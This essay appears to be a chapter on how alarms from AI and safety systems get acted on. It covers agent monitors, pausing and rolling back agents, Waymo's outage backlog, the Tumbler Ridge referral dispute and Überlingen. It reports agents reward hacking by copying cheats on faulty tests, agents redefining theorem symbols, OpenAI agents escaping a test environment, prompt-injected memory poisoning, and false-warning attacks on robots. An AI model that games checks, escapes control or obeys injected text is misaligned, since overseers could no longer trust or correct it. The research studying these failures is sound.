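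The kind of task predicts most of the outcome, which makes the comparison less impressive. Across all 357 runs, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4% of technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent had done anything would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), about the same as the monitor. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the monitor can predict which runs of the same task will go wrong.

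The violations are also uncertain. The rules are based on whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, not on what the email contained, so an agent that carefully removed the personal details would still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. They also calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever without supervision. This follows largely from the model's design, in which an agent's recorded exposure to data can rise but never fall.

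Whether 3.7 steps is enough warning depends on the response. A person could easily miss the deadline if the agent kept working, since several steps may take only seconds. But a software agent can often wait, unlike a robot moving at 2 m/s. One response Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest is to pause the agent until a human approves the next action. Then only the alarm and the pause have to come before the email goes out, and the human can take longer.

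For the same reason, their term "point of no return" is misleading. They apply it to any level from which an agent has more than an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but that is the chance if nobody intervenes. The agent passes the real point of no return when it sends the email. A system that held every outgoing message for inspection would need no prediction, but it would delay a lot of harmless work. A simple monitor that flagged every use of a network tool, and any code run with sensitive data, raised false alarms on 56% of the safe runs.

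## What the responder can do, and to whom

Pausing an agent before it sends an email is unusually easy, because nothing has gone wrong yet and waiting does little harm. But many alarms go off when the machine is moving, the job is half done or the damage has begun. In those cases, a detector helps only if the responder can take a suitable action, and designers often assume that it can.

### Stopping somewhere safe

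When a driverless car can't continue its trip, engineers expect it to reach a *minimal risk condition*. The British standards body BSI defines this in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The car may need one because of a mechanical breakdown, a fault in its driving system, or a situation it was not designed for.

Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry minimal risk. The car only has to be stopped and stable, with the aim of reducing the risk of a crash. Safety is outside the stated scope of SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term. A car parked across the exit of a fire station could qualify. The Cruise car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian.

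Engineers generally accept that a car on a wide shoulder with its flashers on has reached a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asks whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached one too, and separates the condition a system is supposed to reach from the one it actually reaches. A car that can't reach the intended condition has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. This distinction is useful for hand-offs because a message that reads only "minimal risk condition reached" could describe either car, and only the one in the traffic lane urgently needs someone to move it. Slowing or stopping is still the usual response to uncertainty. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) accept that this reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but argue for rethinking it by having cars interact with people.

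A robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't simply freeze either. It has to find a clear surface, lower the pan, let go and move its arm away before it stops. This takes several seconds, so the alarm has to come that much earlier. The robot also needs to know what it is holding. Gao and colleagues note that a gripper can close without securing a cup, so a closed gripper alone doesn't confirm a secure grasp. If the alarm was about the grasp, the put-down routine may depend on the very information that is now in doubt.

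The law gives designers little guidance on how to stop a system safely. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state. Even an escalator, with about the simplest stop button there is, can injure riders by halting suddenly. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

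### Halting an agent halfway through a job

Suppose an AI agent moves £500 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If an alarm halts the agent between the two steps, £500 disappears from the records. The database is then in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

Restarting the agent can make matters worse. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a test environment where agents write code to operate shopping, mail and payment apps. The interruptions came from errors in the agents' code rather than from a monitor, but they likewise left some changes made and others not. In a sample of 200 interruptions, they confirmed 143 partial changes whose outcome they could determine. The agent's next steps did harm in 30 of them. Weighted to match the full collection of interruptions,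 the rate of harm is about 25% (95% confidence interval 16% to 34%).

In 20 of the 30 cases the agent repeated something it had already done. In four it destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled, and in six it made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. All 30 violations were still there when the run ended. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm in the wider sample, because deleting something for the first time doesn't involve a repeated call. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and one small model produced over half of them, so the 25% is a poor guide to how often today's best agents would do this, though it does show that "stop, then carry on" is a risky default.

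*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes a more careful pause. The agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. The software that runs the agent has to enforce the pause. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that none of six widely used agent frameworks fully prevented actions from going ahead after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

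Databases have long avoided half-finished work by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to agents. An agent's changes take effect only after validation, and otherwise the system rolls them back or compensates for them. Compensating means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. Many outside effects can at best be compensated for, because the agent doesn't own the bank or the recipient's inbox. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works, of which 27 included any way to roll back.

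Compensation is also a new operation that can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation needs its own permissions, and that an error message doesn't prove that the original action had no effect. Refunding a payment that never went through would be a second mistake. A natural first step after an alarm is to revoke the agent's access, but the refund may need that access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. That party would need its own access, arranged before anything goes wrong.

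### One user or a whole organisation

A responder can act only on someone it can identify. Many businesses build products on OpenAI's models and send all their customers' requests through one account. If one of those customers tries to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI's detector may flag the requests but be unable to identify the customer who sent them.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of instructions for developers, sets out what happens next. The rules apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. When suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to these models, and the scope depends on how the business has set up its account:

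- If the business has not given each end user an identifier, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation.
- If each end user has a unique identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.
- If the business has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, OpenAI may also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Past the thresholds, it may limit either the one user or the whole organisation.

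A business that thinks it has lost access by mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore it before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI also warns that it is still calibrating the system, which may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

The threshold rule shows how much the identifier matters. In the earlier example, suspending an innocent user cost 100 units and suspending a guilty one prevented 900. Suspending an organisation also costs 100 units for each of its *n* other users, whether or not the alarm is correct, so it is better than doing nothing only when

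p > (n + 1) / 10

If there are no other users, suspension is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 10% chance of being right. With four other users, the chance must be at least 50%, and with nine or more, suspension is never worthwhile. If the attack would do a thousand times as much harm, the limit rises to about 9,000 other users. Suspending a large organisation can therefore make sense, but only to prevent something very serious or when the organisation itself is the suspect.

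The detector may be equally accurate in all these cases. The scope of the response depends on whether a programmer at the business added a field to each request months earlier. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings only for the suspension of a single user. That may just be loose drafting, but review is most needed for the suspension that affects the most innocent people. Anthropic had a similar problem with Fable 5, which it withdrew from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

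Sometimes the responder can act only at the source of the activity or only at its target. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that the source was a group of OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment, and that OpenAI traced the intrusion to the agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own computers but could not switch off the agents.

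### Blocking an act and repairing its effects

Suppose a fraudster's email leads a company's AI agent to save a false bank account number for a supplier. The agent copies the number into a payment template, and another agent starts using the template. A guard then blocks the first payment to the false account. The guard was right to block it, but the template still contains the false number, so the next payment will use it too.

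*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that store and reuse what they learn, distinguishes three outcomes that can be confused when a block is reported as successful. Blocking the payment stops an event. Deleting the false number from the agent's memory repairs the object that caused the event. Correcting the template, and anything else derived from the number, repairs what the survey calls the object's descendants. The survey covers 683 papers and finds much more work on screening memories and blocking actions than on repairing descendants.

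A guard's log can also lead a company to make the wrong repair. If the log records only that the agent attempted a suspicious payment, the company may retrain the model when it should have quarantined a memory. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the suspect memory and tracing its copies before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence of where the copies went. Even then, the company can claim only that it repaired the copies it found. One attack in the survey, SkillJack, creates a reusable skill that remains after the record it came from is deleted.

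### AIR: detect, contain, recover, add a rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that does more than block unsafe actions. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each specifying the tool that triggers it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy. One rule for a household robot covers pouring liquid onto an electrical appliance. After each pouring action, the robot's language model checks whether this has happened. If so, the robot turns the appliance off to contain the danger, cleans up the spill to recover, and abandons the original task. The model then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

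The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks, counted the tasks in which an incident occurred, and judged by hand whether AIR had dealt with each incident. The totals below add up their results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to detect, then respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 counted as repairable | 6.9 s, then 10.5 s |
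| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s, then 22.2 s |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s, then 25.9 s |

The coding agent's perfect repair score covers only 22% of its incidents. The researchers treated 18 of the 25 categories as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, and for these AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. The label seems wrong for some of the 18, such as faulty code, which somebody could presumably rewrite. AIR also checks for incidents after the action, and the robot took about 31 seconds on average to detect an incident and finish responding. That is fast enough to clean up spilled coffee but may be too slow to prevent an electric shock.

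Agents repaired more incidents when the rules included a remedy written in advance. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed the remedy from the rules and left the agents to work out their own. The share of incidents repaired fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent, and the responses took about 30% longer. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead of a developer, some of its remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file", which can leave the responder unable to act even when the rule detects the incident correctly.

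The new preventive rules also seemed to work. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, the coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 to none, and the robot's from 67 to 5 to 2. The coding agent needed only nine rules, so each must have covered several tasks, but reusing the same tasks made the test easier. AIR mistook none of 85 harmless tasks for incidents, but this doesn't show how often the new rules would block harmless plans, and a rule written in response to one accident can easily be too broad.

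### When a rejected cheat still spreads

AIR repairs files and rooms, but an act can also influence whoever sees it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

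Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record with its label, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) went on to cheat. Reversing an earlier acceptance didn't help enough either. When the record included a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

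Rejection reduced cheating from 94% to 34%, still far above the 7% for agents working alone. The record seems to have spread cheating in two ways. An "accepted" label suggested that cheating was allowed, and rejection removed that suggestion. The code itself also showed how to pass an otherwise impossible test, and agents could still read it after the reviewer had rejected the submission and stopped it from counting.

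Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about an unlabeled cheat in the record, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted cheat. The wording of a warning may matter less than where it is posted, because a note from an honest agent in the record itself had almost no effect.

The experiments make cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

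The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case without a planted cheat, involving agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good technique. Fixing the checker would block new cheats, but the old ones would still be in the library, and the first agent had saved the trick in its memory for future runs.

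A responder could remove a rejected cheat from the record, an obvious repair that Vaid leaves to future research. Removal might not be enough for agents that have already read the cheat. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A responder might therefore do best to delete the cheat and restart every agent that had seen it.

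## Who must act, and how many alarms they can handle

Someone has to decide to delete the cheat and restart the agents. An alarm can be accurate, detailed and early and still fail because of who receives it. The person responsible may have more alarms than they can answer in time. Two responders may each think the decision is theirs and give opposite orders. Or a dozen people may see the alarm and none has a duty to act. These problems need different remedies. Hiring more staff, for example, reduces the backlog of alarms but doesn't settle which of two conflicting orders to follow.

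### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog built up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park,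 brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service a day later.

Waymo's account mentions no broken part. The cars recognised the dark signals, asked the question their designers had told them to ask, and waited for an answer. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. By December 2025 it had more than 2,500 cars across several cities, and enough of those in San Francisco asked at once to swamp the people answering. (Cruise's remote staff had connected within five seconds in 2023, but only one car needed them.)

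Waymo gave no figures for the requests, staff or waits, so outsiders can't calculate how far short the staffing fell. Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Smith speculated about several causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless network might have failed along with the power, the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made, or the company's system for sorting and assigning requests might have been poor. Waymo's explanation suggests the queue was the problem, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

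### How a backlog grows

Suppose 100 remote helpers each clear two requests a minute, or 200 a minute between them. A power cut pushes the requests up to 260 a minute. After ten minutes the backlog is

(260 − 200) × 10 = 600 cars

and a car that joins the queue at that point waits 600/200, or three minutes, before a helper even looks at its request. The helpers are working at full speed and may be getting every answer right. Demand exceeds their capacity by only 30%, but the wait keeps growing for as long as the excess lasts.

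How quickly the queue clears afterwards depends on spare capacity. If requests drop to 50 a minute, the helpers clear the 600 cars in four minutes. If requests drop only to 190, clearing them takes an hour.

Waiting cars can also generate new requests. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and warns that a badly managed queue can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. If every ten waiting cars in the example cause one more request a minute, the backlog after ten minutes is about 1,030 instead of 600. Answering the oldest request first may not help, because that car may be stuck behind another one. The helpers would have to free particular cars in a particular order, which Smith thinks may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

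### Why the requests arrive together

Suppose the company has 5,000 cars and, on an ordinary day, each asks for help once every 250 minutes on average, which makes 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the number in any one minute will usually be within about nine of that average and will practically never reach 200. The 100 helpers would be idle 90% of the time, so a manager might reasonably see them as a waste of money and cut their number.

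A power cut can make thousands of cars request help within the same few minutes. An earthquake, a flood or a faulty software update could do the same. Planning for the average load ignores this common cause, which is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that share a sensor. An AI service might face a similar rush after an attack in the news, when many people ask about it on one evening and trigger the same classifier. An attacker can also create a rush on purpose.

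An event that causes a surge in requests may also reduce the number of people who can answer them. An earthquake, for example, could bring down the mobile network or drive remote staff out of their building. Koopman told Insurance Journal that the outage was "just a shot across the bow" and that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

### Asking fewer questions

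If the company in the example gets 260 requests a minute, it could keep up by hiring 30 more helpers, cutting the average time per request from 30 seconds to 23, or cutting requests by 23%. Waymo mainly tried to cut requests. It announced updates that give its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

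Reducing requests to remote workers works at any fleet size, but it also removes a check on the car's decisions. How much that matters depends on how often the workers corrected the car rather than confirming what it was about to do, which Waymo didn't report. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman would add permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

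A queue also changes the calculation behind the threshold rule. When helpers are idle, an unnecessary request delays the car by a few seconds. With 600 cars waiting, it blocks the road for minutes, so a car should have to be more uncertain before it requests help. A car needs a fallback for when no answer comes. Staying in the junction is a poor one, so after half a minute it might be better to pull over if the car can.

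Human reviewers at an AI service can also receive more alarms than they can handle. The imagined service raised 10,094 alarms from a million requests. If the requests all come in one day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each alarm, the work takes about 505 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Twenty reviewers would get through 3,200 alarms, less than a third. In effect, the shortage raises the threshold, even if nobody chose to raise it. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, a serious case may wait behind thousands of trivial ones, which is a good reason to include a priority in each alarm, as Claude's self-assessments do.

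### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In a far graver case, OpenAI's reviewers did review the alarm. In June 2025 the company's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent conversations. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. The dispute since has been about what the reviewers should have done after they saw the alarm.

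OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the user had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

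The lawsuits that followed allege much more. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the main claims and the company's response.

| Question | What the lawsuits allege | What OpenAI replies |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the threat look? | The investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. | The company did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. |
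| Who made the decision? | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff, and Altman approved. | The head of global affairs had no part in the decision, and the investigators do not report to him. |
| What was the motive? | Executives put the company's image ahead of public safety. | Political and public-relations factors played no role. |

The quoted denials cover who decided and why, but they don't cover whether any individual reviewer recommended a referral, so that part of the allegation could be true even if the rest is false. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, lists what nobody has yet proved: how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, and whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police would have had to act on the report, and the attack came eight months after the ban.

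### Between the ban and the police

OpenAI was sensible in principle to set a higher threshold for calling the police than for banning a user. The problem is requiring the danger to be imminent, because somebody who will attack in eight months may pose a credible threat today but not an imminent one. OpenAI could close that person's account, which stopped the misuse it could see but didn't address the danger the person posed. The police could have investigated, but they never received the alarm.

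Van Dort (2026) explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that Canadian and American law allow a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but do not require it to, so OpenAI broke no law by staying silent. About a dozen employees had looked at the posts, but none was legally required to report the danger. The bereaved families argue that OpenAI was still responsible for deciding whether to report it, and that it decided badly.

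O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, and under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June. O'Leary did not mention any review of older cases under the looser standard. A week later, Solomon asked for a review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request makes sense because OpenAI may now refer to the police cases that it closed under the stricter rule, but it would also give reviewers a year's worth of alarms at once.

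OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company now handles alarms. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They pass serious cases on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The company doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a referral, which is the point the lawsuits contest.

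Human reviewers can also cancel a detector's valid alarm, as may have happened in the events behind a separate lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers the suit, brought by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. According to her complaint, a human team restored it the next day, although the chat logs named people he was targeting.

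### The lawsuits so far

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia and the local school board then sued to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school. The premier blamed OpenAI for the September cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By mid-November there were 41 suits.

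The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The plaintiffs rely on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California supreme court ruling that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. In a motion to dismiss filed on 18 November, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the American constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. OpenAI also wants any trial held in British Columbia, while the plaintiffs say nearly everyone involved in the review worked in California (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

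The province's claim of "negligent undertaking" bears more directly on hand-offs. The province alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). On that theory, a company can become responsible for acting on an alarm by volunteering, even if no statute requires it to act. The province would still have to show that the authorities or the public relied on the promise. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

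The chat logs could show how specific the threat was, but most of that evidence is still not public. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). On 3 December the federal judge refused to seal the logs entirely, but allowed limited redactions in the court filings and postponed a decision on the complete logs (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

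### The case against easy referral

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues against responding to a tragedy by demanding that companies report anything alarming. If the standard for reporting is too low, people could face a police investigation because of something they wrote in private. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, which would push companies to watch nearly everything people write. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better, but would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. Geist says governments should make companies publish their standards and referral numbers, and write uniform rules if the standards turn out to be too strict.

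Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times, a little over twice a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not said how many led to charges, how many concerned specific victims or how the total compares with earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell how many were justified. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

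In one case that OpenAI cited, the company passed information about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities arrested the user, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and says that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but it may also have put a man in jail based on only his side of a conversation.

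Van Dort would require companies to report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts, rather than the companies or the police, would decide whether to involve the police. The proposal is based on American law on child exploitation, which requires companies to report the material they find to a named recipient, the national centre NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

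A tipline would settle who must receive the alarm, but it would need enough staff to handle the reports. Suppose OpenAI sent a tenth as many reports about violence, or 70 a day, and each took an expert two hours. The tipline would need about 18 experts on duty every day for that company alone. It would also expose private conversations to another organisation before anybody had established that the danger was real. Geist's objection therefore still applies to a tipline with a low bar for reports, but it applies much less to a rule that keeps the current bar and requires each company to name who decides, by when and on what grounds.

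Liability may also discourage companies from screening conversations. The Korean column points out that a company that screens may carry more responsibility than one that doesn't, and that it risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. Similarly, American law on child exploitation requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, so the incentive not to search can't be overwhelming, at least for plainly illegal material. Talk of violence is much more ambiguous, so the fear of wrongly reporting someone or wrongly staying silent may deter companies more.

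### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The two units communicate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the collision in a 2004 report. Forty-three seconds before impact, the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

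Either plan could have worked alone. The controller's plan would have taken the Tupolev below a Boeing that stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have taken it above a descending one. But TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller did not know it had intervened and repeated his order to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio 13 seconds before the impact, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and the message did not get through to him.

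The rules were unclear about whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, a similar conflict had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide, and about 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision.

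In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation rules, made the order of precedence explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. Once a crew reports that it is following one, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule doesn't assume that TCAS is always right. Its instructions come in matching pairs, so a crew that obeys the controller can defeat the other crew's correct response, and both crews need to know in advance which voice the other will follow. (TCAS must itself give way to a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground.)

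Precedence would not have solved everything that went wrong that night. The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, an arrangement management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual version of his collision alarm and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did get an alarm about two minutes before the collision. Zurich was responsible for the aircraft, so they telephoned Zurich repeatedly but could not get through.

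## How attackers exploit the hand-off

The controllers in Karlsruhe were cut off from Zurich by accident, but an attacker who understands how an alarm leads to a response can cause similar failures on purpose. The attacker can trigger the response when nothing is wrong, overwhelm the responder with false alarms, study the responses to learn what the detector misses, or disable the safety layer itself. Defences exist against all of these attacks, but they tend to make the system less convenient for honest users or weaken the protection against ordinary accidents.

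### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, to protest a plan to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services. Mission Local (2023) followed four of them on bicycles one Saturday night, when they stopped three cars, compared with about ten on their best night that week. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a car with a cone on it flashes its orange side lights and stays put until somebody removes the cone. The companies' staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

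Neither company would tell KQED why a cone had this effect, and Waymo said the group misunderstood how its cars worked. Still, stopping is a sensible response to a strange object on the hood, which might be blocking a sensor or have landed there in a crash. The harm came from the response, which left a car standing in the street. The city's transport agency refused to endorse the protest because disabled cars were already getting in the way of buses and emergency crews.

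This kind of attack takes little time. If placing a cone takes ten seconds and the car is out of service for ten minutes, the company loses a minute of service for every second the protesters put in.

The protest also changed how likely an alarm was to be correct. Suppose that nine out of ten objects on a car's hood used to mean real trouble, and that after a month of protests only one in a hundred does. The detector is as good as before, but *p* in the threshold rule has dropped from 90% to 1%, which favours a milder response. Making the cars less likely to stop would be dangerous. Less than three months later, a Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it. It would be safer to keep the stop and speed up the recovery, for example by having a remote worker check the cameras and move the car to the kerb. That takes staff time, and the worker might miss something the cameras don't show.

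Remote help can also fail. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew finally had to come out.

Wan and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in three planning programs from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They defined situations in which a car should keep going, such as when every obstacle is off the road. They automatically varied thousands of simulated scenes and recorded each time the program failed to keep the car going in those situations. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop a car permanently. One program added a fixed safety margin around every stationary object, even one lying off the road, and treated the lane as blocked if too little room was left. A smaller margin would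 prevent some of these stops but leave less room for error when the sensors locate an object inaccurately.

Such stops also happen by accident, but as Wan and colleagues point out, an attacker can cause them more often and choose where they happen, such as outside a fire station. Records of accidental stops are therefore a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do.

### False warnings

A spoken warning is harder for a remote worker to check than a visible object such as a cone. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a language model and added false safety warnings to the transcript of what the robot heard. They tested four models with seven sets of instructions. When the instructions treated the audio as trustworthy, the most effective warnings stopped the robot in about 68% of trials. Telling the model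 to distrust all audio cut this to about 12%, but by the researchers' measure, all four models then kept less than 7% of their response to genuine hazards.

The instruction didn't always keep the robot working, either. One model rarely halted but kept breaking off its task to acknowledge the warnings, so 98% of its trials were still disrupted. (That model often stalled even without an attack, and the false warnings accounted for only about 31 percentage points.)

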